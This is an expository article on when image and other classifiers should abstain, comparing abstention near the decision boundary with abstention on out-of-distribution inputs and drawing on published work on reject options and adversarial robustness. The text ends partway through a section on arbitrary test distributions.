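# Abstaining on noise and other out-of-distribution inputs, compared with abstaining near the decision boundary

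## Two reasons for a classifier to abstain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or assign a stretch of brain recording to a stage of sleep. Ordinary classifiers always return a class. A classifier with an abstain option (also called a reject option) may return none, and a person or a fallback procedure then takes over. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out rules for when a recognition system should reject an input.

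A classifier seems to have two reasons to abstain. The input may lie so close to the boundary between two classes that either could be right, or it may be unlike anything in the training data, which leaves little reason to trust the classifier's answer. An image of random pixels is an extreme example of unfamiliar input. Researchers disagree on whether these are separate reasons to abstain or the same reason described in two ways.

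### From an input to a class

To a neural network an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10 (a standard dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles), has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and ends with one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

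$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −95, −98 and −99 also give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so an input with very low logits for every class can get the same confidence as one with a high logit for its best class. The probabilities of the known classes always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

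The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. An input's geometric margin is its distance to the nearest piece of that boundary. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), a paper on classifiers that may abstain when attacked, defines the margin as the largest radius $r$ such that every input within $r$ of $x$ gets the same class as $x$. Distance is measured in the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Margin and confidence are related, but one can be high while the other is low. Confidence depends on the gap between the logits at $x$, while the margin depends on how far $x$ must move to close that gap, and so also on how quickly the logits change around $x$.

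A classifier that can abstain has a rejector as well as a predictor. The simplest rejector is a threshold, which returns the top class if its probability is at least $t$ and otherwise abstains. The rejector can also be a filter that stops odd inputs before they reach the predictor, or an extra class in the network with its own logit. Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline abstains on any input whose margin is below a threshold, while their proposed method, CARL (Combined Abstention Robustness Learning), trains a network with an additional "abstain" class. In any of these designs, a stricter rejector usually reduces errors among the answers but leaves more inputs unanswered.

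### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives the usual names for the two kinds of abstention. Ambiguity rejection is abstaining because several classes are plausible for the input, and novelty rejection is abstaining because there was little or no training data like the input.

They tie both to a standard decomposition of prediction error. Fix an input $x$ with target $Y$, and imagine drawing many training sets $D$ and fitting a predictor $h$ to each. The expected squared error at $x$ is

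$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \mathrm{bias}(h(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D(h(x))$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$ is the randomness in the target. Two patients with identical measurements can have different diseases, and more training data won't change that. (Statisticians call this term "noise", but it is unrelated to noise images.) The bias is the gap between the average fitted prediction and the true average target. It is large when the model is too simple, for instance when a straight line has to separate classes that a curve divides. The variance measures how much the prediction at $x$ depends on which training set was drawn. Hendrickx and colleagues assign bias and randomness in the target to ambiguity, and variance to novelty, since nothing constrains the prediction at $x$ without training data nearby.

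They call the two scenarios mutually exclusive, which seems too strong. The terms add, so an input can have high randomness and high variance at once. Their own medical example, a sleep-stage classifier whose developers had only recordings of adults, could easily produce such a case. The classifier was 77.7 percent accurate on adults and 66.8 percent accurate on children, and a rejector built on an outlier detector turned away most of the children. A child's recording that falls halfway between two sleep stages would be both novel and ambiguous.

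*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes more practically. Overlapping classes and wrong labels in the training data lead to ambiguity, while a shift between training and deployment or a rare object leads to novelty.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes produce them. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and class B one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The log-odds in favour of B at $x$ are

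$$\frac{(x+2)^2 - (x-2)^2}{2} = 4x$$

so the boundary lies at $x = 0$, the margin is $|x|$, and a perfect classifier has confidence $1/(1+e^{-4|x|})$. The density at $x$, the average of the two bell curves, measures how common inputs around $x$ are.

| Input | Margin | Log-odds for B | Confidence | Density | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | ambiguous |
| $x = 2$ | 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | ordinary |
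| $x = 5$ | 5 | 20 | almost 1 | 0.0022 | unfamiliar |

A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low would abstain only at $x = 0$. Inputs around $x = 5$ are about 90 times rarer than inputs around $x = 2$, yet $x = 5$ has higher confidence and a larger margin. The problem gets worse farther out, with log-odds of 40 at $x = 10$.

If $x = 5$ came from one of the two classes, it almost certainly came from B, so the classifier's output is correct under that assumption. But a reading of 5 from a jammed sensor belongs to neither class, and the log-odds don't account for that possibility.

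The two parts of the survey's definition of novelty also give different results for this example. Simple linear classifiers fitted to different samples from these two classes would nearly all put $x = 5$ in class B, so the variance there is close to zero and $x = 5$ would not count as novel by the variance term alone. It does count under the looser wording (little or no training data like the input), which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use.

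The point $x = 0$ is not entirely typical either. It lies in the dip between the two bell curves, and about 95 percent of inputs fall where the density is higher. An ambiguous input can therefore also be slightly unusual, which makes it easier to confuse the two reasons for abstaining.

Some methods distinguish between the two reasons. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction, which tries each label on the new input and keeps the label if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples are at least as strange, by a chosen measure, as the new input with that label. With two classes, the result is one label (accepted), both labels (an ambiguity rejection) or no label (a novelty rejection).

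Suppose strangeness is the distance from the class mean, past data are plentiful, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $x = 0$ the input is two standard deviations from the mean under either label. About 4.6 percent of examples lie at least that far out, so the method keeps both labels. At $x = 5$ the input is three standard deviations out even under the better label. Only 0.27 percent of examples lie that far out, so the method rejects both labels. This separates the two inputs as one would want, but the result is sensitive to $\varepsilon$ and to the measure of strangeness. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the method also rejects both labels at $x = 0$ and reports that input as novel. If strangeness is instead one minus the softmax probability, the method treats $x = 5$ as an excellent member of class B.

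### Inputs from outside the training distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting OOD inputs as a separate problem from selective classification, which is abstaining on uncertain inputs within the training distribution.

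Image benchmarks tend to use a narrower definition. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD if it contains no object from any of the classifier's classes. The children's sleep recordings are OOD in the broad sense but would not be under this definition, since children go through the same sleep stages. The narrow definition is also easy to misapply. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from Places, a scenery collection that researchers had been using as OOD data for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Of the images they could judge, 59.5 percent showed an object from one of those classes.

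OOD inputs range from near OOD, which resemble the training data, to far OOD, which don't. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) introduces a dataset built around this scale, with over three million images from an industrial sorting machine. One task is to tell apart 12 types of wheat, with other foods as near OOD and things like glass and stones as far OOD. Further out are "extreme" OOD photographs from unrelated public datasets, and synthetic images. Inputs that look less like the training data aren't necessarily easy to detect. In the paper's tests of 22 detection methods, even far and extreme OOD inputs remained an unsolved problem.

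The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random in-distribution input above a random OOD one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The result depends heavily on which OOD inputs the experimenters pick. In the one-dimensional example, if every OOD input is at $x = 5$, a detector that ranks by confidence has an AUROC of about 0.001, because only about one in-distribution input in 700 lies further from the boundary. A detector that ranks by density has an AUROC of 0.999. If the OOD inputs are at $x = 0$ instead, the confidence detector has an AUROC of 1 and the density detector has 0.95.

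An adversarial example is a real input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make the classifier err. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi let the attacker move each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. If a correctly classified input has a margin smaller than the permitted change, the attacker can turn it into an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on such examples. In the same paper, Laidlaw and Feizi describe adversarial examples both as inputs far from the training distribution and as inputs that mostly should barely cross a decision boundary of a robust classifier. If both descriptions are right, an adversarial example gives both reasons to abstain.

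### Kinds of noise

"Noise" covers several quite different sets of images, even though pure noise looks like the cleanest test of unfamiliarity because it shows no object. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes two common kinds, with 10,000 images of each. In uniform noise, each colour value is an independent, evenly distributed draw from the range 0 to 1. In Gaussian noise, each value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped to the same range. That distribution is so wide that clipping sets about 31 percent of the values to exactly 0 and another 31 percent to exactly 1. The Gaussian images are therefore mostly speckles of fully saturated colour, with much more contrast than uniform noise.

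Shuffled-pixel noise is a real photograph with its pixels in random order, which keeps the colours but destroys the shapes. Smoothed noise is blurred random noise. Its neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as they do in photographs, so it looks like soft blotches instead of static. A detector that relies on fine texture might catch uniform noise easily but miss smoothed noise.

Independent noise images also resemble one another. The average brightness of a uniform-noise image at CIFAR-10 size almost never differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.02. Testing a classifier on ten thousand of these images may therefore be close to repeating one test ten thousand times, unlike testing it on ten thousand varied photographs. An experimenter can also alter a noise image until the classifier becomes confident on it. This adversarial noise tests whether the classifier can withstand a deliberate search,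 which is harder than handling randomly drawn noise. Laidlaw and Feizi report how often their classifiers abstain on "pure noise" but do not say how they generated it.

### What follows an abstention

The two reasons for abstaining call for different responses. When a medical classifier assigns similar probabilities to two diagnoses, a further test or a second doctor may provide the information needed to tell them apart. More training data of the same kind would not help much if the classes really overlap. When the scan comes from a broken scanner or a type of patient absent from the training data, a second classifier trained on the same data may be just as wrong. Someone should check the equipment and whether the classifier was built for this task. If the unfamiliar inputs are legitimate, the remedy is to collect training data like them.

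If the sorting machine can't tell which of two wheat types a grain is, the grain can go to an inspector, but a piece of glass has to be removed from the food, and somebody should find out how it got in. Krumpl and colleagues also list sensor failure and poor lighting among the causes of OOD inputs. Because sensors can fail, Bitterwolf and colleagues include synthetic images in their tests to represent faults such as a failed camera. One can't collect training examples of every fault in advance because, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, a sensor can break in many ways.

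If a system returns only "abstain", its user can't tell which response is needed. This is a practical reason to distinguish the two reasons for abstaining, but it doesn't show that a classifier can do so. In the one-dimensional example the density was known exactly, but nobody knows it for images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network, like the toy classifier, is highly confident on inputs far from its training data.

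Researchers disagree about whether closeness to the boundary is enough of a reason to abstain, if it is measured well and the network is trained suitably, or whether unfamiliarity needs its own score. If it does, it is unclear how a classifier should trade off the two scores, and whether any score learned from the training data can detect inputs that the data never contained. It is also unclear whether a detector for OOD inputs can ignore adversarial examples, since they may be both OOD and close to the boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi observed that classifiers trained with CARL usually abstain on pure noise, and offered this as evidence that there are reasons to abstain other than closeness to a boundary. That conclusion requires that noise images are not close to the boundary, which abstention alone does not show.

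## The case for abstaining near the decision boundary

On one view, closeness to the decision boundary is reason enough for a classifier to abstain. Most of its mistakes are there, because the classes are hardest to tell apart near the boundary. An attacker who can change an input only slightly also has to start with one near the boundary to change its label. The rule also needs no model of what inputs look like. Applying it to an image requires checking whether a slightly different image would get a different label, without working out whether the image is a typical photograph.

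### Chow's rule

The mathematics behind this view is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957) wanted the best possible design for a machine that recognises characters, and so treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference, with weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In the simplest version a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. If the classifier answers with the most probable class at $x$, its expected cost is the probability that this class is wrong. Chow's rule is to abstain when that probability exceeds the cost of abstaining:

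$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > c$$

If an error is five times as bad as an abstention, $c$ is 0.2, and the classifier answers only when its top class has a probability of at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with two classes, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a method can learn which side of the threshold an input falls on without estimating the exact probabilities.

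The proof that no other rule does better is short. The average cost is

$$\int p(x)\,\mathrm{cost}(x)\,dx$$

where $\mathrm{cost}(x)$ is $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$ if the classifier answers at $x$ and $c$ if it abstains. Taking the cheaper option at every $x$ makes the integral as small as possible. The density $p(x)$ multiplies both options alike and can't change which is cheaper. A rare input should therefore get an answer whenever the answer is likely enough to be right. The rule even stays optimal if some inputs become more common after training, provided that the class probabilities at each input stay the same.

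In the one-dimensional example, with classes centred on −2 and 2, suppose the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error. The classifier then abstains when its confidence is below 0.9, which happens within 0.55 of the boundary. This band contains 6.8 percent of inputs, and abstaining there reduces wrong answers from 2.3 percent of inputs to 0.5 percent. Abstaining on the rarest 5 percent of inputs instead would withhold almost only correct answers and leave nearly all the errors, because those inputs all lie more than 3.6 from the boundary, where the classifier is almost never wrong.

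Users often can't put a number on $c$, for instance because the harms from errors and abstentions are measured in different units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, considered two other goals: answering as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below a target, and getting the lowest error rate while answering a required share of inputs. They proved that both goals lead to the same strategy as Chow's, which ranks inputs by expected error and abstains above some threshold (deciding at random for inputs exactly on it, if there are enough to matter). How common different inputs are affects the threshold but not the ranking.

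All of this assumes that the true class probabilities are known. Chow took the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise as given, but a trained classifier has only estimates of the probabilities. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those estimates are inaccurate, and a separate threshold for each class can do better.

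*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) considers the case where the cost of an answer is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right class. The expected cost then has two parts, one for how ambiguous the input is and one for how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). An ideal rejector would count both, but the classifier can't observe the second. The paper also shows that the optimal rejector is equivalent to a threshold on a density ratio. Because that ratio is a decreasing function of the expected cost, the threshold rejects the inputs with the highest expected cost, whether or not they are unfamiliar.

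### From confidence to distance

Chow's rule measures doubt as a probability, while the margin measures it as a distance. In the one-dimensional example the two are equivalent, since confidence there depends only on the distance from the boundary. In a neural network they can differ, and this matters under attack. The network's confidence can go from high for one class to high for another over a tiny distance, and an attacker will look for places where it does. The margin can't change that abruptly, because moving an input by some distance changes its margin by no more than that distance.

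Laidlaw and Feizi base their margin rule on this. They start with an adversarially trained network that always answers (the base classifier) and make it abstain on every input whose margin is at most a threshold $g$. They expect it to abstain on most adversarial examples and still answer most natural inputs, which should be far from a robust classifier's boundary.

The margin of a deep network is too hard to compute exactly, since that means finding the nearest point on a very complicated boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore attack every input with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input in small steps towards a different label and pulls it back whenever it gets further than $g$ from where it started. If the search finds another label, the margin is at most $g$ and the classifier abstains; otherwise it answers. The search can miss a nearby input with a different label, so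 with a weak attack the classifier will answer some inputs on which the exact rule would abstain. The search also makes the classifier slow, which is one reason Laidlaw and Feizi went on to develop CARL, their jointly trained alternative.

### What the margin rule guarantees

Laidlaw and Feizi judge an abstaining classifier by two kinds of error. Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong by changing each pixel value by less than $e$. Abstaining on a perturbed input doesn't count as an error. A classifier that always abstains therefore has a natural error of 100 percent and an adversarial error of zero.

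The signed margin of an input is its margin if the base classifier labels it correctly, and minus its margin if not. Let $F(r)$ be the share of inputs whose signed margin is at most $r$. Laidlaw and Feizi's Theorem 1 is then

$$\text{natural error} = F(g), \qquad \text{adversarial error} \le F(e - g)$$

The first part follows from the definitions. The classifier returns the right class exactly when the base classifier is right and the margin exceeds $g$, that is, when the signed margin exceeds $g$. The share of all other inputs is $F(g)$.

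The second part uses the lemma that moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its signed margin by at most $d$. The proof compares two inputs a distance $d$ apart, each at the center of the largest ball in which the label stays the same. The radius of each ball is that input's margin. If the inputs have different labels, the balls can't overlap, so the two margins sum to at most $d$. If they have the same label, the ball around the first input contains a ball around the second with a radius smaller by $d$, so the second margin is at least the first minus $d$.

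To get a wrong answer past the rule, an attacker needs a perturbed input that is on the wrong side of the boundary by more than $g$, which means its signed margin is below $-g$. The attacker can only lower the signed margin by less than $e$, so the original input must have had a signed margin below $e - g$. At most a share $F(e-g)$ of inputs meet that condition.

If $g$ equals $e$, the bound is $F(0)$, the error rate of the base classifier on unperturbed inputs. No attack within the limit can then cause a wrong answer on an input that the base classifier gets right. The true adversarial error can be lower than the bound, because the attacker must also reach a point where the classifier gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The classifier abstains throughout any wrong-class region narrower than $2g$, because no point in it is more than $g$ from a boundary.

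### The rule on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

To estimate $F$, Laidlaw and Feizi attacked the base classifier at several radii and recorded how often the attack succeeded at each. For CIFAR-10 a normal distribution with mean 0.0298 and standard deviation 0.0406 fitted the results well at small positive radii. The attack radius $e$ is 8/255, or 0.0314. At $g = 4/255$, the values of $g$ and $e - g$ are the same, so both formulas give

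$$F(0.0157) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.0157 - 0.0298}{0.0406}\right) = \Phi(-0.35) \approx 0.364$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The next table compares the formulas with what Laidlaw and Feizi measured, in percent.

| Threshold $g$ | Natural error, formula | Natural error, measured | Adversarial error, bound | Adversarial error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
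| 4/255 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 29.2 |
| 8/255 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 23.1 | 11.7 |

The match for natural error is close partly because the same kind of search produced both the estimates of $F$ and the decisions to abstain. The adversarial bound is nearly exact without abstention and becomes looser as $g$ grows. Slivers may explain some of the gap, but the measured adversarial error only counts attacks that worked, and a better attack might have found more errors.

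The same experiment gives good evidence that errors cluster near the boundary. At $g = 4/255$ the classifier abstained on 30.1 percent of images, and wrong answers fell from 22.9 to 7.0 percent of all images, so about 53 percent of the images within 4/255 of the boundary had been misclassified. Doubling the threshold to 8/255 added another 17.6 percent of images to the abstentions and reduced wrong answers to 2.6 percent, so a quarter of the images between 4/255 and 8/255 from the boundary had been misclassified. The classifier mislabeled only 5 percent of the images further than 8/255 from the boundary.

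The rule causes many abstentions on CIFAR-10 because the average signed margin is slightly smaller than the attack radius. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the fitted mean margin is 0.887 and the attack radius is 0.3. With $g$ also at 0.3, the classifier abstained on 7.7 percent of the digits, and Laidlaw and Feizi's attack failed to produce any wrong answers. The abstention rate depends mostly on how far the inputs are from the base classifier's decision boundary.

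### Robustness against accuracy

Raising $g$ lowers the adversarial error and raises the natural error. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that with two classes this tradeoff holds for any choice of abstention region. They keep the decision boundary fixed and enlarge the region. The natural error then rises by the share of ordinary inputs that lie in the added part and were classified correctly before. The adversarial error falls by the share of perturbed inputs that lie there and were misclassified before. Both errors change as long as the added part contains inputs of both kinds.

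The theorem holds wherever the region is, so it isn't a reason to put the region around the boundary. In the next part of their analysis, Al Makdah and colleagues assume that the region is there, because inputs near the boundary tend to be classified with low confidence and are prone to error.

For inputs that are single numbers, Laidlaw and Feizi worked out a condition that the best abstention band around the boundary must meet. At every edge of the band, the density of perturbed inputs that would get a wrong answer must have the same ratio to the density of ordinary inputs that would get a right one. If the ratio were higher at one edge, the designer could widen the band there, narrow it elsewhere, and stop more attacks for the same natural error. The best band may therefore be wider on one side of the boundary than on the other, which a single margin threshold doesn't allow. They also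 suspected that a threshold that varies across the input space would work better.

Al Makdah and colleagues found the same trade-off on MNIST with four classifiers that abstain when their confidence is too low. Each classifier had a different limit on how fast its output could change with the input. With the loosest limit, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 expanded the abstain region to only a tenth of the input space, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 added the rest. With the tightest limit, the region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose. A confidence threshold is therefore hard to adjust in a network whose output changes sharply, which is another argument for measuring distance.

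The trade-off is milder than it looks, because these definitions of natural error count an abstention as a wrong answer. Chow instead assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and $c$ to an abstention. The total loss per hundred unperturbed images is then 22.9 for the CIFAR-10 classifier that never abstains, $7.0 + 30.1c$ for the one with a threshold of 4/255, and $2.6 + 47.7c$ for the one with a threshold of 8/255. The threshold of 4/255 beats never abstaining if $c$ is below about 0.53, and 8/255 beats 4/255 if $c$ is below 0.25. The widest band is therefore the best of the three, even without an attack, if a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as an abstention.

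### The cost of rejecting slightly perturbed inputs

Laidlaw and Feizi's definition of adversarial error counts abstaining on an untouched image as an error, but not abstaining on the same image after an invisible change to one pixel. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that abstaining on slightly altered inputs is also harmful. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read correctly, a person may have to step in. An attacker who can force abstentions at will can put the system out of service without causing a wrong answer.

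Chen and colleagues' main example is CCAT, a method that trains a network to have calibrated confidence under attack and then rejects inputs with low confidence. On MNIST it rejected only 1.82 percent of unperturbed digits. But they could make it reject 99.30 percent of the test digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.02.

One proposal is to penalize a model for rejecting a perturbed input, with a penalty that never increases with the size of the perturbation. In one version, the penalty is 1 for perturbations up to some fraction of the maximum size $e$ and 0 beyond that. In another, the penalty for a perturbation of size $r$ is $(1 - r/e)^t$, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as $r$ grows to $e$. The attacker aims for either a wrong answer or a rejection, whichever is penalized more.

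This seems to hurt the margin rule much less than it hurts CCAT, because the margin changes no faster than the input. An attacker who may change an input by $r$ can force an abstention or an error only if the signed margin is at most about $g + r$. On MNIST with $g = 0.1$, Laidlaw and Feizi's fitted distribution puts 3.3 percent of digits below 0.1 and 3.6 percent below 0.12. A change of 0.02 could therefore force an abstention or an error on only about an additional 0.3 percent of digits. The comparison is rough because the two networks and their training differ, but 0.3 percent is far below the 99.30 percent for CCAT.

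Chen and colleagues object to wide bands but not to the margin rule itself, which they use in their own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). They note that Tramèr proposed the same kind of check in 2022, in a paper arguing that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them. They chose a small threshold, $g = 0.0055$ (1.4/255), so that the classifier rejects about 5 percent of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 images it would have labelled correctly.

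They also proved a bound that shows how the width of the rejection band affects error. Suppose a two-class classifier must correctly label perturbed inputs when the perturbation is at most $\alpha e$, and may either correctly label or reject them when it is larger, up to $e$. With a margin threshold of $\delta e$, its error is at most the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the base classifier within the larger of $(\alpha + \delta)e$ and $(1-\delta)e$. A wider band can prevent more wrong answers on large perturbations, but it can also reject more inputs with small ones. For example, suppose the base classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly, and each is at least $\tfrac{3}{4}e$ from the boundary. With a threshold of $\tfrac{1}{4}e$, the classifier labels every input correctly under perturbations up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e$, and never gives a wrong answer under larger ones up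 to $e$. A threshold of $e$ would also prevent wrong answers, but the classifier would reject every unperturbed input less than $e$ from the boundary.

On CIFAR-10, the margin rule beat a confidence threshold on networks trained the same way. With ordinary adversarial training and attacks up to 8/255, the total loss, which counts wrong answers and penalized rejections, was 0.433 for the margin rule and 0.500 for the confidence threshold. With attacks twice as large, which were not used in training, the losses were 0.829 and 0.895, so both rules failed on most images. On MNIST, the confidence threshold did better when the penalty for rejection fell slowly as the perturbation grew, because the margin rule tends to reject inputs with large perturbations.

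Chen and colleagues took more care over their attacks than Laidlaw and Feizi did in testing the margin rule. The adversarially trained margin classifier kept 60.7 percent of its CIFAR-10 answers safe against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. It kept 57.4 percent safe against an attack that looks for inputs where the network is confidently and consistently wrong, which the check of nearby inputs therefore misses. This modest difference suggests that Laidlaw and Feizi's 11.7 percent figure for adversarial error is somewhat optimistic.

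### An input far from every boundary

A classifier that follows the margin rule answers whenever the nearest boundary is far enough away. This makes sense only if inputs far from every boundary are safe to label. The assumption holds fairly well for natural CIFAR-10 images, since only 5 percent of those more than 8/255 from the nearest boundary got the wrong label.

For inputs unlike the training data, neither Chow's proof nor Theorem 1 supports abstaining only near the decision boundary. An input that can't occur under the training distribution has $p(x) = 0$ in Chow's integral, so answering and abstaining there are both optimal. Theorem 1 covers natural inputs and small changes to them, since $F$ is the distribution of their margins. In the one-dimensional example, the rule would put the jammed sensor's reading in class B. Al Makdah and colleagues' trade-off also disappears where there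 are no ordinary inputs, because abstaining there doesn't raise the natural error. A designer could therefore add those regions to the band without raising that error, if there were a way to recognise them.

A defender of abstaining near the decision boundary can reply that no rule learned from data can guarantee anything about inputs absent from that data. The defender can also hope that a robust network will place unfamiliar inputs near some boundary anyway, and Laidlaw and Feizi's margin rule did abstain on most of their noise images. But training pushes the boundary away from training examples, and in regions without any, the boundary's position depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

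## The case for abstaining far from the training data

Another view is that a classifier should abstain on inputs far from its training data, however confident it is. No nearby training example supports one label over another, and nobody has checked whether the classifier extrapolates correctly to those inputs.

A classifier can assign an input a large margin even where the training data don't support its prediction. In the one-dimensional example, with classes centred on −2 and 2, the usual classifier puts $x = 10$ in class B with a margin of 10. A second classifier could agree with the first up to $x = 8$ and switch back to class A beyond that. Only about one input in two billion lies beyond 8, so the two classifiers would agree on any realistic training set. Yet the second puts $x = 10$ in class A, with a margin of 2. Each margin is the true distance to that classifier's boundary, but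 the training data give no reason to prefer either boundary.

### Attackers who can move an input any distance

The margin rule protects against an attacker who can move an input only a short distance. But a small change to an image's pixels can greatly change its features, the numbers in the last layers from which the network computes the logits. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if an attacker can move the features any distance.

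An attacker that could move the features anywhere would win, because it could move the features of a cat onto those of a dog. Balcan and colleagues therefore restrict the attacker to a randomly chosen line through the input's features (or a plane, or another flat subspace of low dimension). The attacker knows the classifier and the line, and may put the features anywhere on it. The correct label stays the same because the image itself has hardly changed.

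They proved that if a classifier must always answer, this attacker has a substantial chance of success on most inputs from at least one class, however far apart the classes are and whatever the shape of the boundary. This is because at least one class must fill half or less of any sphere around the data. If the sphere is so large that all the inputs are practically at its center, a random direction from an input of that class leads to a wrong label about half the time or more.

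Abstaining near the boundary doesn't fix this. If the boundary is flat, almost every line crosses it somewhere, and an attacker who keeps moving the input along that line past the crossing can make the margin as large as they want. The classifier would then give the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Balcan and colleagues' own classifier instead stores the features of every training example and finds the one nearest to the new input. If that example is within a threshold $\tau$, the classifier returns its label, and otherwise it returns "don't know". A point far out along the attacker's line is usually far from every training example, so the classifier abstains. To cause an error, the attacker has to get within $\tau$ of a training example from another class.

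Let $r$ be the distance from the input's features to such an example. The attacker's line passes within $\tau$ of the example only if the angle between the line and the direction to the example is at most $\arcsin(\tau/r)$, which is 30 degrees when $\tau$ is half of $r$. A random line falls within 30 degrees of that direction with probability 0.33 in two dimensions, 0.13 in three and 0.0006 in ten. If the attacker controls $n_3$ of $n_2$ dimensions, the probability shrinks roughly as $(\tau/r)^{n_2 - n_3}$ when $\tau/r$ is small. With many training examples from other classes, the attacker's chance of passing within $\tau$ of any of them is at most the sum of the chances for each. The classifier is therefore safe if the classes are far apart compared with $\tau$ and the attacker controls only a few of many dimensions.

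But if $\tau$ is too small, the classifier also abstains on ordinary inputs. Balcan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that balls of radius $\tau/2$ cover nearly all of each class, and that each ball is probable enough to contain a training example. Any two points in a ball are at most $\tau$ apart, so every ordinary input in the ball gets an answer. High dimension helps against the attacker but makes this condition harder to meet, because covering a spread-out class takes many more balls. The condition is realistic only if the features of each class form tight clusters.

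To get such clusters on CIFAR-10, they used contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related images close together in feature space and other images far apart. Related images are images of the same class in the supervised version and altered copies of one image in the self-supervised version. The classifier has a second threshold, $\sigma$, and deletes every training example within $\sigma$ of an example from another class. The table gives results in percent for an attacker with a random line in 512 dimensions.

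| Features | Rule | Wrong answers, no attack | Wrong answers, attack | Abstentions, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | flat boundary, always answers | 5.6 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Supervised | $\tau = 2$, no deletion | 5.7 | 33.4 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | $\tau = 2$, $\sigma = 2$ | 4.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Supervised | $\tau = 3$, $\sigma = 3$ | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| Self-supervised | $\tau = 2$, $\sigma = 2$ | 2.1 | 3.1 | 49.9 |
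| Self-supervised | $\tau = 3$, $\sigma = 3$ | 1.1 | 1.2 | 33.4 |

When no training examples were deleted, a third of the images could still be attacked successfully. In 512 dimensions, a random line hardly ever passes much closer to an example than its starting point is, so the features of these images must already have been within a distance of about 2 from a training example of another class. The classes were not separated well enough for the theorem to help, and deleting the stray training examples mostly fixed this.

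These results are good evidence that a margin can't protect a classifier whose features an attacker can move a long way, but weaker evidence that nearest-neighbour abstention would stop a real attacker. Balcan and colleagues computed the attacks in feature space without searching for images that have those features, and they acknowledge that their model is an abstraction. A real attacker also doesn't have to accept a random direction. Balcan and colleagues extended the theorem to attackers whose directions are somewhat predictable, but the error bound grows in proportion to how concentrated the directions are, so it is useless against an attacker who can aim precisely.

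### Test inputs that may be anything

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) draw training inputs from a distribution $P$ and allow test inputs from any distribution $Q$. They assume that one unknown function from a known class gives the correct label for every input, in both training and testing.

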